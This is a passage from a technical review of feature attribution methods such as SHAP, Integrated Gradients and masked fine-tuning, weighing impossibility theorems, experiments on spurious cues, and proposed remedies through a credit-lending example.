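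The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input without changing it nearby. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and fix the model's outputs for inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, with f(1) = 0.3. By completeness, the score is 0.3 − f(0). The fixed outputs don't determine f(0), so changing the slope of the line between 0 and 0.8 can produce any score. Bilodeau and colleagues do this for one model that rises near the input and another that falls, choosing the slopes so that both get the same score. In their construction the other features have no effect on either model, so those features' scores don't distinguish the models either. Any rule that uses only the scores must therefore treat the two models alike.

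Tilting the line also shows that two models that behave identically near the input can get completely different scores. The proof covers SHAP with independent filling-in. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling-in but have not proved one.

Related results were narrower than this theorem, which applies to any input and shows that the scores of even one model can mislead. Fokkema and colleagues, for example, had proved that attributions can fail as advice near the boundary between two decisions. The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues, since checked by computer in the proof language Lean, applies only when several models disagree.

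### Small changes and simple curves

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete and don't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for small enough changes to the input, a gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that hardly does. This is almost true by definition, since the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Complete and linear methods can fail at the same task however small the changes are, because their scores still depend on the output at the baseline.

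How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on where the model's slope changes, which the gradient doesn't show. Model B's gradient is −0.6 when the feature is 1. Based on that gradient, someone would expect lowering the feature to 0.2 to raise the output to 0.78, but the output falls to 0.24.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of a score misleads on average in a very simple family of models:

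f(x) = axⁿ − x

Here n is a whole number of at least 2, and a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input is 1, and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. They conclude that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

For example, if n is 2 and the average of x² is 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. If a is 1, the score is −0.75, although increasing the feature raises the output. The score and slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

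The proof treats the baseline's average as 0, a condition that the published statement leaves out. The result doesn't hold for every baseline. With the single point 0.8 as the baseline and n = 2, for example, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. Data often do have an average of 0, because developers commonly rescale them that way.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem can't rule out the possibility that training never produces the awkward models in the proof, and they tested this on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria and the ages of shellfish) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs), and trained ten networks with different seeds on each.

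They then took 20 test examples per dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels. They derived the right answers for two tasks from the recorded outputs.

- **Recourse:** would raising the feature or lowering it give a higher output? The rule predicted "raise" if the score was above a threshold.
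- **Spurious features:** does the output vary unusually strongly with this feature? The rule predicted "yes" if the score, ignoring its sign, was above a threshold.

They tried 40 thresholds for each task, so that the results would not depend on one choice of cut-off.

| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all cases | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Often close to guessing, but generally better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero | Close to guessing |
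| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Sometimes much better than guessing | Close to guessing |

These were ordinary networks, with accuracies from 80% to 100% on the classification tasks, so the failures also occur in models that weren't designed to produce them. But they don't show that trained networks bend like model B, because the recourse rule would fail even on a straight line. If f = 2x and the baseline is 0, someone at x = 1 gets a score of 2 and someone at x = −1 gets a score of −2, although raising x raises the output for both. If the baseline is the average and as many people are below it as above it, the sign of the score correctly predicts the effect of raising x half the time.

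In a linear model, dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would solve the problem, but the recourse rule used the raw score. Using the raw score probably also explains why the minimum was a better baseline in the tables. Nobody is below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score always matches the sign of the slope. Zero was the average of the rescaled data, so many people were on either side of it.

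The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading scores, and weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were fairly simple, which would explain why gradients did well there. The image results are hard to apply to saliency maps, because people look at regions of a map and the test changed single pixels. A single pixel has so little influence that changing one by less than 1% of its range did not change the output at all, because of rounding errors.

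Christoph Molnar replies to such criticism from experience in the Mindful Modeler post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He reports, as anecdotes, that in his projects SHAP usually gave much the same picture as other methods, including plots of how the output changes with a feature. Agreement with those plots is reassuring, because they would reveal a bend like model B's. Agreement among complete methods alone would be less reassuring, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that the axioms push those methods' scores together anyway.

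### Running the model again

A lender that wants to know how a model's output would change if an applicant used less credit can lower that figure and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly in this way, then querying the model until the answer is clear.

They also worked out how many queries it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user picks n random values within a distance δ and checks whether the output ever moves. If the model ignores the feature, the user will always conclude correctly that it does. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of noticing is

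1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This is because an output with a limited slope can't rise to ε and fall back instantly, so it has to be above zero over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of landing in that stretch, so five queries find the effect 92% of the time. If the output peaks at the edge of the range, the stretch is half as wide, and it takes about eleven queries to reach 91%.

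The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 queries. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, though a smarter search might need far fewer queries on the models people use in practice.

Querying shows the lender how the model responds, but not whether the model learned those responses from the data. Large changes to one feature can also produce descriptions of people who don't exist, as removing a feature does. And the lender has to know which inputs to test, which is difficult when the concern is that the model has learned something nobody thought of.

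### Cues that nobody suspects

People often recommend attributions for finding spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. In one well-known success, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but that cue was easy to see and to recognise as wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To create models that rely on such a cue, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They did this with photographs of dogs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays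 used to estimate bone age.

They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with it. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

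| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, model that uses the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal model: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Image without a tag: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

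A highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model relies on it. An engineer who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will find it highlighted if the model uses it (first row), but the maps highlight it only somewhat less when the model ignores it (second row). In the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). Guided Backprop had the highest scores in every row, which fits the earlier finding that its maps barely change when the weights are scrambled.

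The third row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect anything and has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The numbers alone don't prove this, since the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But two networks' maps can differ for many reasons, and the study doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal models would be. In any case, the engineer has only one model, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was harder to reveal than the tag, since all four methods struggled with it even on images that contained it.

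Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
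|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so it can test for a tag directly. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the flawed model. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful, but their median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not they were warned. The median stayed at 4 for people who saw no explanation.

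*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, so researchers can compare them. The two results are compatible if explanations contain traces of a cue that a statistical comparison can detect but a person looking at one model would miss.

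### Features that could not have changed the prediction

In a series of papers, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and others raise the more basic objection that exact Shapley values can give the most credit to a feature that made no difference to the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a model with two features, each either 0 or 1, and explains its output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

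| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. Yet if all four input combinations are equally likely, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from the overall average of 0.75 to 1, but learning x₁ after x₂ lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning x₂ second doesn't change it, so the average effect is 0.25.

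In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this kind of inference. A rule could also score zero, as x₁ does, if it helped in combination with some rules and hurt in combination with others. Nothing suggests that this happened in the study, but we can't rule it out from the scores.

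The critics define importance in terms of logic. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how often the two ideas conflict by testing every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two whose answer never changes. That left 65,534 functions, each with 16 possible inputs.

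| Problem | Functions where it occurs at least once | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The figures by function look much worse than those by input because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of answers, unlike anything that training on real data would produce, so neither column estimates how often a lender's scores would have these problems.

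In one worked example of an irrelevant feature ranking first, a model outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 would flip the output, but changing feature 1 would not. Even so, feature 1 scores 0.17 and the others score −0.12 each.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that feature 1 plays no part in either keeping the prediction or changing it. This is their answer to the possible objection that the feature's positive score counts towards an output of 1, not the actual output of 0. They also found that irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones of the same sign in 11.65% of the functions.

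A better objection is that the two methods measure different things. Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output, and outputs are higher on average when x₂ = 1. The axioms require a score of 0 only for a feature that doesn't affect the output for any input, and x₂ does affect it when x₁ is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They reply that a measure of importance should still give irrelevant features a score of 0, and they prove that no minimal set of changes that flips a prediction includes an irrelevant feature. This is a good reason not to use Shapley values to decide what an applicant should change, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong as a description of how the applicant differs from the average.

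Another weakness of relevance, which its defenders discuss less, is that the guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. A feature still counts as relevant if it can affect the decision only for a 19-year-old with forty years of credit history. Whether a feature is relevant can therefore depend on outputs that no training data determined, much as scores based on removing features do.

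The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing definition and software but keeps Shapley's formula, and Létoffé and colleagues blame what the formula averages. They replace the expected output with a v(S) that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The new scores are consistent with feature relevance, but they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For complex models, their program, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, such as the training data. This also avoids most of the impossible combinations.

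Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They report essentially no correlation, which fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but not a small dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things.

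Part of the disagreement may come from SHAP's approximations. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that SHAP's ranking of features almost never matched the ranking by exact Shapley values on small models where they could calculate both. But they treated all inputs as equally likely when calculating the exact values, while SHAP normally takes its baseline from data, so some of the mismatch could come from the different baselines.

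Defenders of SHAP also point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. Citations are no evidence that the scores describe a model correctly. If later experiments confirmed a discovery, that is evidence that the scores pointed to something real, but the reason to believe the discovery is that the experiments confirmed it.

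## Ways to bring attributions closer to what people expect

Averaging over retrained models, querying a model directly and predict-select-verify each address part of the problem, but all three can still involve inputs unlike anything in the training data. The most direct remedy is to add such inputs to the training data.

### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. Each training step works as follows.

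1. The program takes a batch of labelled texts.
2. For each text, it decides at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, and then which ones.
3. It removes the other tokens with the replace function that the explanations will use.
4. It adds this incomplete copy to the batch with the original label, which doubles the batch.
5. It updates the weights on the whole batch as usual.

Ideally, the copies would lack the tokens that an explanation method removes. But some methods run the model thousands of times to explain one text, which is far too slow during training, so Hase and colleagues remove tokens at random instead.

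A copy of a positive review keeps the label "positive" even when it has lost all its positive words. Over many copies with words removed, the loss is lowest when the model's output matches how often texts with the same remaining words are positive. If no words remain, the best output is the share of all texts that are positive.

The importance of "good" was 0.45 in the single-word classifier A and 0.05 in B because the two treated MASK differently. Developers could fix this by also training both classifiers on masked copies. If half the words in the dictionary are positive, both should learn to output about 0.50 for MASK, so "good" would have an importance of about 0.45 in each.

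The same reasoning applies to the lender with two identical columns for credit use. If training sometimes blanks out one column, the model has to learn to predict from the other. In the ideal case, Shapley values computed with blanks are equal for the two columns, whatever the seed. They match the scores from conditional filling-in, because the model has learned to predict from whichever features are present. Like those scores, they don't show which column the model uses. Plain gradients can still differ between the columns and across seeds, because the model never trains on rows where the two columns hold conflicting values.

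### What the training changed

In tests on BERT, Hase and colleagues found that Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 percentage points and nearly eliminated the differences between replace functions. The main drawback was probably the extra computation, since accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Scores on the standard measures often got worse, with comprehensiveness falling in 39 of 40 comparisons across eight explanation methods and five datasets. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument, because making unfamiliar inputs familiar should not have changed the results so much if those inputs had little effect on the measures. They therefore warn against choosing an ordinary model just because its explanations score better.

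The results for Sufficiency were more mixed. The table gives the average scores in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, after Counterfactual Training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model | Integrated Gradients, after Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 43.76 | 32.91 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 20.78 | 9.05 |
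| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 1.22 | −2.98 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 9.72 | 4.99 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 13.19 | 4.66 |

Random search, which keeps the best of many random selections of words, got much worse only on SNLI. Integrated Gradients improved on all five datasets, so the training did not make every explanation look worse. It may have improved because its baseline was a text made entirely of MASK tokens, which is much closer to the incomplete texts in the new training data.

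Random search also beat LIME on Sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points. This comparison favored random search, which picks its answer by calculating Sufficiency, whereas LIME fits a weighted sum without calculating Sufficiency at all. On Comprehensiveness, LIME did better than random search in seven of ten comparisons.

Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues designed, was the only method that consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random selections, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves. They recommend using it with Counterfactual Training, because a search can otherwise exploit a model's odd reactions to incomplete texts.

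### Whether it explains the right model

Hase and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee that Counterfactual Training removes the influence of the seed and the model prior, but they expect it to help because it makes the outputs for incomplete texts also depend on data. The most direct test would be to compare how much a word's score varies between seeds before and after training.

Counterfactual Training also produces a different model. If a lender trains a second model this way and uses it to explain the first model's refusals, the explanations may be wrong. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to explaining a model by retraining it. Counterfactual Training avoids the objection only if the lender deploys the new model, and even then it can't explain the old model's past refusals.

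The lender therefore has to plan for explanations before it trains the model. Someone who buys a finished model, or can only send it queries, can't use this remedy.

### Three ways to test explanations on incomplete inputs

Other researchers have used training on incomplete inputs to evaluate explanations. ROAR, from Hooker and colleagues, retrains the model after removing the features that scored highest. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) presents EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to evaluate explanations. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) uses masked fine-tuning to prepare the model itself for missing words, much as Counterfactual Training does.

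| Design | Model that receives the incomplete inputs | Can it judge a single explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New copies, retrained for each method and each share of features removed | No |
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluation model | Yes |
| Masked fine-tuning | The model that people use | Yes |

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues scored every pixel of every training and test image, then replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour. They trained networks from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy fell further than it did after random removals, the scores had probably identified informative pixels. They trained 1,350 networks in total, covering 18 methods, three datasets, five removal levels and five repetitions.

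Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random scores. Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of an image did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single attribution map.

Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the tested network, but it doesn't change the original scores, which can still depend on how the original network responds to unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one they explained. Duplicate information can also distort the results. If ROAR removed one of the lender's two identical columns, the retrained model would use the other and lose no accuracy, so the removed column would seem unimportant even if the original model had relied on it entirely.

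ROAR results can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred the saliency maps before running the test. A blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet one type of blur improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. The figures were 76 and 78 for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce side effects.

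The improvements may still be genuine, because blurring can make a noisy map more useful without adding information, just as averaging several poor measurements can give a better estimate. Song and colleagues made a simpler and more convincing comparison on photographs of birds. They removed half of each image at random, without using the network to choose which half. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can make up for scattered gaps but not for a missing head or wing.

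ROAR therefore favours maps that highlight solid regions, whether or not the network relied on those regions. Song and colleagues still consider the test useful, but recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its result. They tested only images, and the bias could differ in text or in a lender's table, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

### A separate judge

EVAL-X can detect Trojan explanations, such as those from the earlier selector that highlights commas for one class and full stops for the other. The evaluation model that Jethani and colleagues use learns to predict the outcome from any subset of the input, so it doesn't learn to treat the selector's choices as a code for the class. If commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews, it learns that a comma is no evidence either way. It would then predict poorly from a highlight made of commas, which would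 expose the explanation. Jethani and colleagues also used this idea to build an explanation method, REAL-X, and reported advantages for it in quantitative tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

The weakness of EVAL-X, as Hase and colleagues point out, is that its judge is a different model from the deployed one. The judge can show that the selected words are good evidence about the outcome, but the deployed model might have used other words. EVAL-X is therefore better suited to checking whether an explanation contains real evidence than to explaining why a particular model gave its answer.

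### Making missing words normal

Masked fine-tuning avoids the need for a separate judge. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, they choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens. They tested this on two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger model failed to train properly in up to three of five runs.

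When every token was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning did at least as well as that guess, so they had learned to respond sensibly to having no information.

Masking words based on an explanation isn't random, so Madsen and colleagues also checked texts with the highest-scoring words masked. They compared the network's internal values for these texts with its values for randomly masked ones. The texts consistently passed as in-distribution only with masked fine-tuning. They point out that passing such a test can't prove that the inputs are in-distribution, because the test can only detect a difference.

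They then masked the top-scoring words step by step, recalculating the scores each time, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. The table shows the average gap in percentage points for SST-2 and for bAbI-2, one of the artificial reasoning tasks. Higher is better, and a negative gap means that masking the top-scoring words lowered performance less than masking random ones.

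| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best order in which to mask words | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Single removal, with signs | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient, without signs | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods that mask words are consistently the most faithful. Their results clearly support this on SST-2, but on bAbI-2 Integrated Gradients did as well as single removal. Like Comprehensiveness, the test favours methods that mask words, and the search in the first row optimises the test result directly. Signed scores also help, because they let a program remove only the words that favour the model's answer.

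The study doesn't compare masked fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show how much masked fine-tuning improved the scores. Madsen and colleagues left out this comparison because they consider the test invalid for a model that has not learned to handle masks. Their method also relies on models such as RoBERTa that already have a mask token from earlier training. For text generators, they suggest adding a mask token, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of its prompt are redacted.

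### Building the explanation into the model

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have since extended masking from fine-tuning to all of training. Their 2026 model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and writes text by filling in masked tokens, so it trains on incomplete texts from the start. Every prediction must also pass through a layer of concepts, such as a topic or tone.

Just before choosing a token, the network splits its internal code into three parts. One is a weighted sum of known concepts, which come from a library of over 33,000 that the developers named in advance. Another is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, which the network finds for itself during training. The third is whatever is left over. The final step is linear, so the logit for each possible token is exactly

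logit = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Suppose the logit for "loan" is 6, with 3 from the known concept "personal finance", 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing "personal finance" at this step lowers the logit by exactly 3. Nobody has to choose a baseline or replace a word to calculate this drop, and the contribution is part of the computation that produced the answer.

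After instruction training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89% of the total size of these contributions. This figure includes concepts that had no human label in advance, so it doesn't measure how much of each prediction people can understand. Another language model rated how well the known concepts' labels matched the words they promoted, giving an average score of 3.81 out of 5. Known and unknown concepts also overlapped more during instruction training, which makes it harder to treat their contributions as separate.

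A contribution can be numerically exact even if its label is incomplete. In an example from Guide Labs that closely resembles a Trojan explanation, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would not know that gender had affected the answer.

The exactness applies only to the final step, not to how the words in the prompt activated the concepts. To explain that, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. In training, each token is either masked or present, but Integrated Gradients also uses blends, such as a code halfway between "mask" and "loan", which the model may not have seen. Guide Labs' description of the route from mask to word as passing through states the model trained on therefore seems too generous. The four interpretability measures that Guide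 Labs reports all concern concepts, so they don't show whether the scores for words are faithful.

Guide Labs fixes the list of known concepts and the meaning of "absent" before training, which makes explanations from different runs easier to compare. But runs with different seeds still produce different weights, so the contributions can differ. Even a model that anyone can read has this problem, as the earlier example of two identical columns showed.

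Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with about 57.8% for six models of similar size. Those models had used two to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept layer may not have caused the gap. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five comparable models averaged about 45.4%. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concept layer had a small effect on ability that did not grow with scale. That is encouraging, but all these models are small by current standards.

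Guide Labs describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a token. It does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Its third kind of explanation, which retrieves related training texts, shows only that those texts are similar to the output, not that they influenced it.

### Stating what the score compares

The easiest remedy is to describe the model and the scores better without changing either. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that anyone publishing attributions should report. The right-hand column below applies it to the refused applicant, using invented details.

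| Item | What the lender would report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | A tree model trained on the lender's old loans; the risk score for one applicant |
| Features and display | Five groups of credit bureau columns, with signed scores |
| Baseline | 1,000 past applicants, whose average risk was 0.30 |
| Replace function | Values from those applicants, regardless of this applicant's other details |
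| Combinations of features tried | All of them |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, linearity and consistency |
| Approximation and random choices | Exact calculation for the 1,000 applicants chosen |
| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the model is randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | The result of at least one test of each |
| Known problems | Credit use and late payments are correlated |

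Sarpong and Commey's own credit example shows how easily such a report can leave something out. They describe the calculation as free of sampling error, although the baseline is a sample of 1,000 records. They also report a test of faithfulness but no test of stability, which is on the checklist.

A more serious gap is that no item covers whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining. The item on random choices covers only the explanation method's sampling. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem, but a lender could already report how often the top feature stayed the same across, say, 20 retrained models.

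The checklist is for researchers and reviewers, and few applicants would want to read it. The lender might currently tell the applicant, "The most important factor in our decision was your credit use." A version based on the checklist could read:

> Our model gave you a risk score of 0.68. The average for a group of 1,000 past applicants was 0.30. To see where the difference came from, we swapped your details for theirs in different combinations. Your use of available credit accounted for 0.17 of the difference, more than any other detail. This figure does not measure how much your score would fall if you used less credit.

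This version drops the word "important" and states what the lender compared. Its last sentence rules out reading a score as the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, which is one of the misreadings Sarpong and Commey have found in published studies. They also warn against concluding that a feature caused the prediction, or that it matters more than another outside the model.

Better wording can't fix a poor attribution score. If the 0.17 depended on a blank that never occurred in the old loans, an honest notice would have to include that, and the applicant would still not know what the model had learned about credit use. The new notice is also much longer than "high credit use", and the lender may have to give four or five reasons.

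It is unclear how much such statements change what readers conclude. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread charts even though they had standard tutorials. The chat assistant in *Explanation Navigator* helped people more, but it combined its warnings with better explanations, so the benefit may not have come from the warnings. Researchers could run a cleaner test by showing two groups the same scores, with the usual caption for one group and the new notice for the other, and asking both what would happen if the applicant used less credit.
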